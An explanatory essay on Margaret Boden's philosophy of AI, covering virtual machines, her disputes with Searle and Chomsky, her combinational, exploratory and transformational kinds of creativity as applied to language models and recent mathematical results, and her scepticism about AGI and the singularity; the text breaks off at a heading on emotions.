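# Margaret Boden on the nature of AI, machine creativity and the singularity

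## Who Margaret Boden was and what she thought AI is

Margaret Boden (1936–2025) was a British philosopher and cognitive scientist who used ideas from computing to explain how minds work. Cognitive science is the study of the mind that combines psychology, philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and computer science. Boden taught at the University of Sussex from 1965, wrote one of the first books to explain artificial intelligence (AI) to people outside the field, and later produced a theory of creativity that covered both human artists and computer programs. She thought that a machine could in principle match the human mind, but that nobody was likely to build one.

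Boden came to AI indirectly. She studied medicine at Cambridge because she wanted to be a psychiatrist, took a second degree there in philosophy, taught philosophy at Birmingham for three years and then went to Harvard for psychology, according to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025). There she came across *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. It "changed my life", she later wrote, in a line that her colleague Steve Torrance quotes in the Cognitive Science Society's *Remembering Margaret A. Boden*. The book compares the plans that people act on to computer programs. It describes a plan as a hierarchy of instructions whose smallest unit is a loop. Someone hammering a nail, for example, checks whether the head is flush, strikes if it isn't, checks again, and stops when it is. Boden saw that this approach might extend to the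 whole of psychology, including the neuroses and purposes that already interested her.

In the early 1970s, Boden started a Cognitive Studies Programme at Sussex with the vision researcher Max Clowes and the philosopher Aaron Sloman. The philosopher Andy Clark recalls that the programme hired him in 1984 on condition that he learn to program. In 1987 the programme grew into the School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences, with Boden as founding dean. She died on 18 July 2025, aged 88.

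### What she meant by AI

Boden opened *Artificial Intelligence: A Very Short Introduction* (2018) by saying that AI seeks to "make computers do the sorts of things that minds can do", a definition the British Academy Review quoted when it interviewed her that year. The definition is broad because minds not only reason but also see a cup and reach for it, which people seldom call intelligent. A program that interprets a camera image therefore counts as AI just as much as one that proves theorems.

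Boden thought AI had two aims. The technological aim is to get useful things done by whatever method works. The scientific aim is to use the concepts and models of AI to answer questions about human beings and other living things. A chess program that wins by searching millions of positions a second meets the technological aim but does little to explain how people choose a move. Boden herself was mostly interested in the scientific aim.

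She also thought of intelligence as many different capacities rather than a single quantity. In *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016), she described it as a space of diverse capacities for processing information. So AI's progress can't be measured on a single scale, since a system may far exceed people in some capacities and lack others entirely.

This is why she kept the successes of AI apart from the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, meaning a single system with the breadth of human intelligence. In a 2016 interview, Oxford University Press's *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*, she said the pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s had hoped for such a system, in which vision, language, learning, creativity and motor control would all work and help one another. Instead, she said, the field had produced "lots of computer intelligences, each of which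 is very narrow". (She was speaking before general-purpose language models existed.) Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far surpasses human intelligence across the board, and the singularity is the supposed point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and improves itself beyond human prediction or control. Boden called the singularity "nonsense" because it presupposes a general intelligence that she thought nobody was close to simulating.

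### Virtual machines

Boden's confidence that a computer could in principle have a mind, and her doubt that bigger computers would produce one, both come from the idea of a virtual machine. A virtual machine is the information-processing system that a program defines, as distinct from the hardware it runs on. One of her examples was the word processor. Its user moves words and deletes paragraphs, although the hardware contains only circuits switching between electrical states. The paragraphs are still real, because deleting one changes the printed page.

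She compared this with an orchestra. The wood, metal and gut of the instruments have to obey the laws of physics or there will be no music, but the audience listens to melodies, harmonies and variations. Anyone who wants to explain why a passage sounds unresolved will talk about chords, not gut strings. The physical and musical descriptions are both true of the same event, and neither can replace the other.

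Hardware and virtual machine can also vary independently. One computer can run both a word processor and a chess program, and the same word processor can run on different makes of computer. Hardware and virtual machine can even be organised differently. Researchers have often run neural networks, in which many simple units work simultaneously, on processors that carry out one instruction at a time. Boden held that the mind is a set of virtual machines running in the brain. On that view, a psychologist describes the virtual machines, a neuroscientist describes the tissue that runs them, and the virtual machines could in principle run on something other than tissue. She told Oxford University Press that there is "nothing magical about the mind/brain".

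But a faster processor only makes a word processor run faster, and doesn't turn it into a chess player. Some virtual machines may need more computing power to run at all, but somebody or something still has to supply them. In the same interview, she said, "We need powerful ideas, not just powerful hardware." She then made the stronger claim that human-level AI would require a complete theoretical understanding of human psychology. The idea of a virtual machine doesn't support that claim. Evolution produced minds without any theory of them, and engineers who train neural networks on data regularly obtain abilities whose workings they can't explain.

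The best-known objection to this view came from the American philosopher John Searle, who debated Boden on British television in 1984. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following an English rulebook that told him which Chinese characters to pass out in response to those passed in. To people outside, the room would seem to understand Chinese, even though Searle understood none of it. He argued that a computer running a program likewise manipulates symbols by their shape, without access to what they mean.

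In *Computer Models of Mind* (1988), Boden replied that Searle was looking for understanding in the wrong place, because it is people, not their brains, who understand Chinese. She also pointed out that Searle in the room does understand something, the English rulebook. A program resembles the rulebook in that its instructions make things happen in the machine, and she thought this causal link gave even a simple program a first toehold in meaning. An instruction that reliably makes a computer fetch a number is still very different from a word that refers to a teapot, and explaining how to get from one to the other would take a theory of meaning, which Boden's reply does not supply. But the reply does weaken Searle's premise that a program is nothing but shapes.

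### Programs as theories of the mind

If minds are virtual machines, then a program can be a psychological theory, and running it can show what the theory implies. Boden applied this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977), the book that made her name. She examined actual programs in detail, asked what each contributed to psychology, and discussed the social dangers of AI in a late chapter. She also made the unusual choice of using "she" as the general pronoun throughout, which she described to Torrance as "one for the sisters".

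One of the programs was a simulation of neurosis that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby had developed in the 1960s. Colby gave it beliefs like those of a woman in psychoanalysis, each with a number for its emotional weight. When the belief that she hated her father conflicted with the belief that she ought to love him, the program's measure of anxiety rose, and it rewrote the belief about hating him in ways that Freud had described. The new belief could be that she hated somebody else, such as a boss, or that her father hated her.

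Freud had listed such defences without specifying when a person would use one rather than another. Colby's program had to choose between them, so he tied the choice to the level of anxiety. Boden thought much of the value of writing a theory as a program was that the programmer has to fill in steps that a prose writer can skip. She learned as much from what the program did badly. To shift hatred from a father to a substitute, it had to find someone who resembled him, but it could compare only a few coded features. People notice such resemblances by drawing on a vast store of knowledge, and psychoanalysts had no account of how they do it.

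Colby (1973) took much the same view in *Book Review*, a review of Boden's first book, *Purposive Explanation in Psychology*. Colby called AI "a type of theoretical psychology" and credited it with adding a new formal method to psychologists' existing surveys, interviews and experiments. A working program shows that a theory is complete enough to run, but not that people work the same way. Quite different programs may give the same output, and psychologists can only decide between them by experimenting on people.

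Not every philosopher shared Boden's enthusiasm for the method. Hilary Putnam, who had himself proposed in the 1960s that mental states resemble the states of a computing machine, reviewed her essay collection *Minds and Mechanisms* for the *London Review of Books*. In his review, *Machines with a Point of View*, he called the book "somewhat breathless" and complained that she surrounded strong claims with judicious disclaimers. His criticism of her manner was fair, but the disclaimers matter because so much of what she believed about AI depends on the difference between what is possible in principle and what is possible in practice.

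### Two kinds of consciousness

She was most cautious about consciousness, a word she thought covered two different things. Functional consciousness is the information-processing side of awareness, such as the difference between attending to something and ignoring it, or between thinking deliberately and reacting without thought. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side, such as the taste of sugar or the terror of seeing a tiger.

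Boden told Oxford University Press that programmers could model all of functional consciousness and had already modelled some of it. Her example was LIDA, a project based on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain contains many specialised processes working unconsciously and in parallel, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when one of them broadcasts it to all the rest. In 2016 LIDA was still largely a verbal plan, though part of it ran and could solve problems. Boden liked to add that the theory itself drew on AI. Bernard Baars, the neuropsychologist behind it, had taken his inspiration from the "blackboard", an early AI design in which separate programs post their results to a shared memory for others to read.

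Boden thought that nobody was in a position to say whether a computer could have phenomenal consciousness. She argued that hardly any philosophers or psychologists claim to know what it is, that almost nobody believes the few who do, and that no one can say how it arises in human beings.

People tend to overlook that Boden's argument counts as much against the critic who is sure that silicon can never feel anything as against the engineer who announces a conscious machine. A philosopher who believes that the felt side is nothing more than the functional side would reject her starting point. Sloman, her colleague at Sussex, held a similar view and tried to explain felt qualities as internal states of the mind's virtual machine. If he was right, her own theory of mind already contained the answer. She knew his work well but still called the question a philosophical mystery.

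### *Mind as Machine* and the quarrel with Chomsky

Boden told the British Academy Review that *Mind as Machine* (2006), her history of cognitive science, "captured my life's work". The philosopher Vincent Müller, in *Review of Margaret Boden, ‘Mind as Machine’* (2008), estimated its two volumes at around a million words. Boden argued that the field is held together by a single idea, that the mind is some kind of machine, and that researchers had developed this idea in two ways. Some took the machine to be a computer that manipulates symbols. Others, the cyberneticists, took it to be a self-regulating device that uses feedback to stay on course. As a teenager, Boden had seen a famous example of the second kind at the 1951 Festival of Britain, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter's light-seeking robot "tortoises". She thought a theory of the mind would need both traditions, and she admitted that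 psychologists were still a very long way from understanding how the mind as a whole fits together.

The first volume ends with a chapter on linguistics that started a dispute. It centres on Noam Chomsky, who argued in the 1950s that speakers have in their heads a system of rules that can generate endless new sentences. Boden judged that Chomsky "was a Good Thing" for cognitive science as a whole. She also warned readers about the passions that surround him and set out a "tenfold Chomsky myth", ten beliefs that she attributed to his uncritical admirers. These included the beliefs that he had always achieved mathematical rigour and that he was responsible for the fall of behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied behaviour and avoided talk of the mind. Later sections have titles such as "Transformations trounced" and "Linguistics eclipsed".

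Chomsky (2007), in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, replied that virtually every reference to him was "fanciful". He said Boden had named nobody who held the ten beliefs. He also said her charge that his followers drove dissenters out of the field rested on one linguist, who had been a full professor in Chomsky's own department through the years of dissent. He answered the complaint that his school looked only at English by citing his own first work, on Hebrew, and early MIT projects on Turkish and Hidatsa, a Native American language.

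Chomsky also accused Boden of a technical error. She had reported a proof that transformational grammars, the type he introduced in the 1950s, are as powerful as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. She concluded that such a grammar could generate any language, and so doesn't describe anything specific to human ones. Chomsky objected that the proof concerns only strings of words, whereas linguists care about the structures behind the strings. "Old men and women" is one string with two structures, depending on whether the women are old too. His distinction is sound, but the proof still holds for strings. They disagreed about whether such results matter. Boden, who wanted to know what linguists had done for computer models of the mind, thought they did. Chomsky attributed this to her "strangely skewed conception of cognitive science".

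Part of Boden's quarrel with Chomsky was over the meaning of "universal grammar". Boden used it to mean an inborn mechanism specific to language. She doubted that such a mechanism exists, and mentioned the possibility that children learn to speak with a mix of more general abilities. Chomsky uses the term for whatever genetic endowment lets a child, but not a kitten, acquire a language. If that turns out to be a mix of general abilities, he wrote, then the mix is universal grammar. Her doubt makes no sense under his definition, but it is a reasonable question for experiment under hers.

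Boden's *Odd man out* (2008) answered three reviews of the book. She thought that two of the reviewers, Paul Thagard and Jerry Feldman, had engaged with it seriously, but that Chomsky had not. She called his review "sadly unscholarly" and defamatory, and said it would mislead readers about both the tone and the content of the book.

The most useful assessment comes from Ian Roberts, a Cambridge linguist of Chomsky's school, who sent a draft to both Boden and Chomsky. In *The Mystery of the Overlooked Discipline* (2014), Roberts agrees with Chomsky on some important points. Boden gave no sources for the ten myths. She spent five lines on the minimalist programme, Chomsky's main project since about 1991, followed by a paragraph consisting largely of quotations from a hostile review, while she gave rival theories pages of mostly accurate and sympathetic description. But Roberts also found her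 account of Chomsky's work from 1957 to 1965 "clear and largely accurate", which is hard to reconcile with Chomsky's claim that nearly everything in it was made up. The chapter seems fairly reliable up to 1965 but unbalanced in its coverage of later work.

One of Boden's smaller disagreements with Chomsky was about creativity, which she had been writing about for years. Chomsky had traced his interest in the "creative" use of language back to Descartes and Wilhelm von Humboldt. Boden objected that his concept of creativity missed much of what the word covers, including cases Humboldt seemed to have in mind. Chomsky answered that he had always separated the ordinary speaker's ability to produce new sentences from "true creativity", and that his theories dealt only with the mechanisms behind the ordinary kind. Boden's book *The Creative Mind* (1990) was about true creativity.

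## Her three kinds of creativity and how far computers achieve them

Boden defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. In *The Creative Mind* (1990, revised 2004), she tried to explain how people come to have such ideas. As in her earlier work, she used concepts from AI to spell out the steps. She thought that "insight" and "intuition", which people often use to explain creative ideas, only name what needs explaining.

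An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody has had it before. Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, imagined a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had already used the image, but the girl still needed imagination to think of it. Boden wanted to know how minds produce ideas, so she concentrated on P-creativity, which includes H-creativity.

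### Combining, exploring and transforming

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Boden also liked the cartoons that gave Ken Livingstone, a mayor of London known for keeping newts, a newt's crest and tail. Such a combination must have a point, which two ideas chosen at random rarely do. A reader who didn't know that Livingstone kept newts would miss the point of the cartoons.

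Exploratory and transformational creativity both depend on what Boden called a conceptual space, a structured style of thought whose rules determine which ideas are possible. Schools of painting and branches of chemistry are examples. Exploratory creativity means finding new ideas within the rules, which Boden compared to turning off the motorway into a lane that was already on the map. Transformational creativity means changing the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible.

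Boden meant "impossible" literally. A radically original idea is one that the existing rules can't produce, so anyone who claims to have found one should be able to state the rules it breaks. Probably nobody before her had written that thirty-three blind purple-spotted giant hedgehogs live in the Tower of London, but the rules of English grammar could always have produced that sentence. She objected to Chomsky's use of the word "creative" for this reason.

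### From strings to rings

Her favourite example was the German chemist August Kekulé, who proposed in 1865 that the benzene molecule is a ring. In simplified form, the chemistry he started from had three rules:

- A carbon atom forms four bonds and a hydrogen atom forms one.
- Two neighbouring carbon atoms can share one, two or three bonds.
- The carbon atoms in a molecule form a string, which may branch but always has ends.

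A chemist can find hexane by following these rules. The chemist puts six carbon atoms in a row and joins them with single bonds. Each of the four inner carbons uses two bonds on its neighbours and has two left for hydrogen, while each of the two end carbons has three left. That gives fourteen hydrogen atoms, the number in hexane. Someone who worked this out for the first time would be exploring.

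Benzene has six carbon atoms but only six hydrogen atoms, and its hydrogens seemed to occupy equivalent positions. The obvious arrangement is one hydrogen on each carbon, but this is impossible under the rules for a string. A carbon at the end of the string uses one of its four bonds for its hydrogen, so it must use the other three for its only neighbour. That neighbour uses its fourth bond for its own hydrogen and can't bond to a third carbon. The string therefore ends after two carbons, and searching within the rules can't produce a longer one.

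Kekulé changed the third rule by letting the string close into a ring. A ring has no ends, so each carbon can have four bonds, with one to its hydrogen, one to the neighbour on one side and two to the neighbour on the other. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) described this as replacing an open curve with a closed one. The change made a new field possible, the chemistry of compounds built on such rings, which chemists explored for many years. Naphthalene, for example, is two rings that share a side.

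Kekulé said that the idea of the ring came to him while he dozed by the fire. Boden thought that how an idea arose and whether it was creative were separate questions. Whatever the truth about the dream, the ring was transformational because the old rules excluded it.

### The Lovelace questions

In the nineteenth century Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Boden agreed that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but she thought people drew too much from this. She separated four questions that they tend to run together, and answered each in *The Creative Mind*:

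- Can ideas from computing help to explain human creativity? Yes, and this was the main subject of the book.
- Could a computer do things that at least appear creative? Yes, and she thought some programs arguably did so already.
- Could a computer appear to recognise creativity? Yes, because a program that appears creative must already be able to judge its own ideas to some extent.
- Could a computer really be creative? Probably not. She thought the answer depended partly on a moral decision about whether to give a machine the kind of respect we give one another.

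By 2009 she was calling the question of real creativity unanswerable for now, since it depends on unsolved problems about meaning and consciousness.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord (1994) objected that her answers don't fit together. If computers can't really be creative because, as Searle argued, they only manipulate symbols without understanding them, it is hard to see how programs could reveal how Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. This would be a serious problem if Boden had accepted Searle's argument, but she rejected it. Even if a machine failed to earn our moral respect, how it works might still teach us something about people.

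Her answer about recognising creativity concerned what is possible in principle. Alan Turing had imagined a computer explaining why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, even though Christmas is a winter's day. Boden wrote that she did not believe anyone would ever build such a program in practice. Language models now routinely have conversations like this.

### What her programs could do

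The program she discussed most was AARON, which the British painter Harold Cohen began developing in the late 1960s. Cohen wrote rules for drawing in a particular style. To draw a person, AARON first builds a rough 3D model of the body, then draws a line around it. One version used 900 control points for the model, 300 of them for the face and head. Random choices make each picture different. Galleries around the world, including the Tate, exhibited the results. Cohen eventually judged AARON a better colorist than himself, calling it "world-class" and himself "first-class."

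AARON is a clear case of exploratory creativity. Boden pointed out in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998) that every picture from a given version has the same style, and that the program can't look back at a picture and improve it. Cohen made all the changes of style himself by rewriting the code.

Some programs did change their own rules. Karl Sims wrote one that displayed twelve images at a time and let a visitor pick one or two as parents of the next twelve. It bred them by randomly changing the code behind the images, and it could even put one whole image-making program inside another. The offspring often looked nothing like their parents. Boden thought the program was almost too transformational, because artists keep up a style and explore it, which Sims's program could never do. For that reason, the sculptor William Latham allowed only small changes in his own system. It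 produced forms that he could not have imagined but that were all recognisably his.

Her most surprising case came from Sussex, where Jon Bird and Paul Layzell were using a similar method to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regular signal. They used real hardware rather than a simulation, and ended up with a crude radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. The result depended on accidents such as a soldering iron left plugged in. Some theorists had argued that AI could never develop a new kind of sense organ, because programmers decide in advance what a system can detect. The radio was a counterexample, although Boden admitted that nobody could count on repeating it.

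### Is transformation just more exploration?

Critics often complained that Boden never said exactly what a conceptual space was. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, tried to put this right with some mathematics. He began with a universe U that contains every possible idea. A conceptual space C is a part of U. He then split the rules that Boden used to define a space into two sets, R and T, and added a third set, E, for judging the results:

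- R decides what belongs to the space. It gives every idea in U a score between 0 and 1, and C consists of the ideas that score at least 0.5.
- T is the creator's technique for searching. It starts from an empty idea and repeatedly turns the ideas found so far into further ones.
- E picks out the ideas that are valuable.

A community usually shares R, while T belongs to the individual. An expert organist and a beginner may both know the rules for harmonising a hymn tune in the style of Bach, but only the expert can do it at sight.

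Separating R from T also shows that an idea can belong to a space and still be out of reach. A game in *The Creative Mind* happens to illustrate this. A child makes necklaces whose beads represent sums. She may lengthen a necklace only by adding one bead to the second number and one to the total. Starting from 1 + 1 = 2, she can make 1 + 2 = 3, then 1 + 3 = 4, and so on, but she can never reach 2 + 2 = 4, which is also a valid sum. To make it, she needs a different starting necklace or a different way of building, but no change to arithmetic. Wiggins treated a change of technique as a second kind of transformation, distinct from changing what the space allows, as Kekulé did.

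Wiggins then observed that R and T have to be written in some language, and that all the rules one could write in that language form a space of their own, which a creator can search like any other. A new set of rules is worth having if it leads to at least one new idea that meets the standard set by E. Kekulé's ring passes this test because chemists still judged a proposed structure by whether it explained the data. Wiggins concluded that transformational creativity is exploratory creativity one level up, where the creator searches through rules. Bundy (1994), in *What is the difference between real creativity and mere novelty?*, had made the same point informally.

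If they are right, the kind of creativity that Boden admired most is just another search. Wiggins also doubted that it always deserves more admiration than ordinary search. Changing the rules may add only one dull idea to a space, while a search within the existing rules may find a wonderful idea that nobody else could reach.

Boden replied briefly in 2009 that exploration leaves all the initial rules of a space unchanged, while transformation alters some of them. The difference therefore depends on which space one is talking about. Kekulé, for example, transformed the chemistry of his day by exploring the possible rules for building molecules. The objection does rule out the idea that transformation requires some special mental power, but Boden had never believed in one.

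A harder problem for her is that every change of rules, however trivial, makes something newly possible. She admitted that telling a transformation from a "tweak" takes judgement, but her 1998 paper offers some guidance in its discussion of a set of rules that generates Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie houses. Adding a balcony affects almost nothing else in the house, while adding a fireplace affects the whole plan, because the architect decides on it early and many later decisions depend on it. So a rule is fundamental to the extent that other choices depend on it, which one can check in a well-defined space.

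### Language models

In 2009, Boden thought that combinational creativity was the hardest kind for a computer, although it is the easiest for people. A program can easily combine ideas, but to find combinations worth having, it would need the huge stock of associations that an adult has built up over a lifetime. The best program she knew of was JAPE, which used nine kinds of template and a network of over 30,000 entries to make punning riddles such as "What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar." Language models now have many of the associations that JAPE lacked because they learn from vast amounts of human writing, so combination is probably the easiest of her three kinds for machines too.

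Researchers who work on these models have adopted her categories. The 2025 survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* uses them to sort methods for generating new scientific ideas with a model. It predicts that methods based on recombination will give combinational results, and says only that methods which challenge established assumptions may "potentially approach" transformation. This classification is based on how the methods work, not on measurements of what they produce.

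*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) goes further and turns each kind of creativity into an operation that a model can carry out on a problem. The model can take the structure of its solution from somewhere new (combinational), vary a candidate solution while keeping the rules fixed (exploratory), or change the rules or assumptions that decide which solutions are allowed (transformational). The last is close to Wiggins's search over rules. But dropping an assumption to solve one problem is a much smaller achievement than founding aromatic chemistry. If the change doesn't outlast the problem, the model is like Sims's program, which could produce a transformed picture but not a new style.

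*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies move 37 by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as exploratory creativity. The move astonished experts but was legal under the ordinary rules of Go. The paper's examples of transformational creativity are relativity and non-Euclidean geometry.

*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) questions whether the categories are still worth using. It argues that they help academics keep seeing AI as a tool, because "exploratory" becomes "sophisticated search" and then "not really creative". Some people may well reason this way, but Boden did not. She pointed out that most professional artists and scientists, including Mozart, spend nearly all their time exploring.

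### Two results in mathematics

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of these pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement could make it grow essentially faster than that. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

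The Jacobian conjecture was disproved two months later. It concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and use only addition and multiplication to produce another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map can be undone near any point. The conjecture was that such a map can also be undone everywhere at once by another polynomial map. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that he had found a counterexample using the company's language model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026). He credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

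Both results are H-creative, and both look exploratory on Boden's definition, however surprising they were. The counterexample is a map in three variables that the ordinary rules of algebra could always have described. Mathematicians had failed to find it, and many had doubted that it existed, but a conjecture is a guess about what a space contains, not one of the rules that define it. No one had to give up an axiom to get the new map, whereas mathematicians developing non-Euclidean geometry had to give up one of Euclid's axioms, the parallel postulate, before they could have a triangle whose angles don't add up to 180 degrees.

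Bundy raised a case like this in 1994. Larry Wos and his colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory had settled open conjectures with a program that sometimes generated millions of formulas on the way to a proof. At the time, Boden contrasted creativity with "mere novelty", and Bundy thought her theory would have to class these proofs as mere novelty, although a human who found one would get credit for creativity. Her later account avoids this by counting any valuable new find within a space as exploratory creativity. Bundy also suspected that the brute force of such programs is what bothers people, since mathematicians reflect on their methods as they work. That complaint is harder to make about the Jacobian result, because Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, judged that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

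It is much less clear how the model found the map. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong, in *Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), complain that it came without any explanation. They show that some simple properties account for which combinations of variables appear in the map, but they can't yet explain the coefficients. The search may have involved a new technique, which would be a change of T in Wiggins's terms, but nobody can tell from the map alone.

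### Judging what is worth having

Boden predicted in 1998 that judging new ideas would be harder for AI than producing them. Programmers would have to state human values clearly enough to build them into a program, and people can hardly say what they like about a Bach fugue. Those values also change, and critics ignored Bach in some periods. Transformation makes judging even harder, because ideas in a new space may need new standards. A mathematics program called AM, which could alter its own concepts, had built-in rules for what was interesting but still produced far more useless ideas than good ones.

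Language models can learn the values from examples of human judgement, without anyone having to state them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well this works for research proposals in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. Experienced researchers compared proposals in pairs, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The final test contains only the 92 pairs where the researchers felt strongly about their choice. *TASTE* estimates that a human expert would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

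With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from luck. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang reported rerunning the test in November 2026 on three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it, so there is little sign that this ability improves as models get better at other things. A commenter on LessWrong estimated that the human judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 did very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The judges and the model might both do better with more time. Still, the results fit Boden's prediction well, because the same generation of models is strong at producing ideas.

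Mathematics is different because a computer can check whether an answer is right. To confirm the Jacobian counterexample, one checks that the determinant is a nonzero constant and finds two different points that the map sends to the same place. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it with the proof-checking program Isabelle in an entry dated the day of the announcement. Boden had said that the ultimate vindication of AI creativity would be a program whose ideas at first perplexed or repelled us, then persuaded us of their value. The Jacobian result needed no such persuasion, because mathematicians had wanted an answer for decades. Verifying a counterexample in Isabelle doesn't show which conjectures are worth attacking.

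## Why she thought human-level AI and the singularity unlikely

One of Boden's main reasons for not expecting human-level AI was that she thought machines lacked a sense of what matters, which is needed to decide which conjectures are worth working on. She made this case in a public lecture at Cambridge in June 2015 and again in the last chapter of *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016), which is about the singularity.

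### The prediction she was answering

Boden traced the idea of the singularity to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

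The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the name "singularity" for this event. He opened a 1993 article, which the book chapter *Superintelligence* quotes, by predicting "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more optimistic about the consequences and more exact about the timing. Boden gave his dates as 2030 for AGI and 2045 for a superintelligence that would end war, disease, poverty and even death, though Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI for 2029. He based his forecasts largely on the exponential growth of computing power.

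Good's argument describes what would happen if somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, but it gives no reason to think that anybody will. Boden attacked it on this point. "No AGI means no Singularity," she wrote in the abstract of her lecture *Human-level AI* (2015).

### Her argument

The chapter's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence requires AGI first, because a machine has to match human intelligence before it can surpass it across the board.
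2. AGI is possible in principle, because the mind is a set of virtual machines that could run on something other than a brain.
3. In practice, AGI would need a sense of relevance, social and emotional intelligence, and a theory of how the whole mind is organised.
4. More computing power and more data supply none of these.
5. The project would also cost so much that nobody would be likely to pay for it.
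6. AGI is therefore very unlikely, and so is the singularity.

Boden admitted that sceptics like her had no "knock-down argument" and might be wrong. *An artificial threat?* (2016), Physics World's review of the book, summarises her view as being that the singularity will, in practice, never happen. That is a fair account of what she expected, but she did not claim to have proved it. Her conclusion is only as probable as her claims about what AGI needs and what computing power can't supply, both of which have been tested in the last ten years.

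### The relevance problem

Boden described relevance as a conceptual version of the frame problem, which arose in the 1960s among researchers who wanted robots to reason by logic. When a robot moves a cup, it has to account for what has changed and for everything that has stayed the same, such as the colour of the walls and the day of the week, which no programmer can list in full. The conceptual version is the difficulty of getting a machine to identify which facts matter in a situation.

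Boden gave her Cambridge audience an example about picking blackberries. A young man can pick 30 pounds in a day and a young woman can pick 20. How much will they pick if they go together? She said an AI system would answer 50 pounds, whereas adults would smile and suggest it might be a good deal less.

Nothing in the question is about romance. A programmer could add a rule that young couples pick less fruit, but the rule would be wrong if the two were brother and sister, couldn't stand each other, or needed the money. Each of these exceptions has its own exceptions. People see the point at once and don't seem to go through such a list.

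Her other example was a joke her young granddaughter liked to tell: "What do you call two robbers in an underwear shop? A pair of nickers." To get the joke, a listener has to know that "nick" is British slang for "steal", that "knickers" are women's underpants, and that "a pair of" can refer to two people or to one garment. The girl enjoyed the shocked laughter of adults without understanding the joke, and Boden said that no AI system could understand it either.

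Some of the audience doubted that these examples proved her point, and a lively argument followed. Others disputed Boden's claim that AI systems could recognise an animal's face only from the front, saying that Google's and Facebook's systems could already do it from any angle.

### What language models did to the problem

Language models have largely got round the relevance problem in everyday conversation, without anyone having to write down what is relevant to what. Developers train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal connections to make the right word more likely. A story about a young couple sent out to pick blackberries probably won't continue with an accurate total in pounds, so a model has to learn a good deal about how young couples behave to predict such stories well.

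Most of these models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. For each word, a transformer calculates how much weight to give to the words before it, so that "pair" counts for more when the sentence is about underwear. Training sets the numbers used in this calculation. This falls far short of everything Boden meant by relevance, but it achieves some of what she thought would require a theory of the mind.

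Current models can explain both of her examples. This proves little, because a description of the lecture has been online since 2015 and may be in their training data. A better test is a forecast she made in an interview with the University of Sussex, Bealing's *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human* (2018). Boden said it was "sheer fantasy" that a machine could ever "converse in a rich and subtle way" with an educated person about matters of human interest. She knew many colleagues thought she was "nuts" to be so sceptical.

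This forecast failed within about five years. Someone who shares her doubts might answer that the models don't understand what they write. Boden held this view of the programs of her day, and told the British Academy Review in 2018 that they "don't understand language at all". She said that they used canned phrases or relied on statistics about which words tend to appear together. Her example was David Beckham's 1996 goal from inside his own half. A program reporting on the match would have to see why the goal was so special and then find the words to describe it.

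But the forecast was about what a machine would be able to do, and a machine can now do it, whether or not it understands. The technique she dismissed was also closer to the solution than it looked, because today's models still learn from which words appear together, though on a vastly larger scale and with much better methods.

Her lecture named two more obstacles, computer vision and the lack of a "semantic web", a plan to label the information on web pages so that computers could interpret it. Nobody completed the semantic web, but this hardly mattered, because models learned from ordinary pages written for people. The leading models can now also answer questions about what is in a photograph, so the sceptics in her audience were closer to right about vision.

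### Emotions and the whole mind

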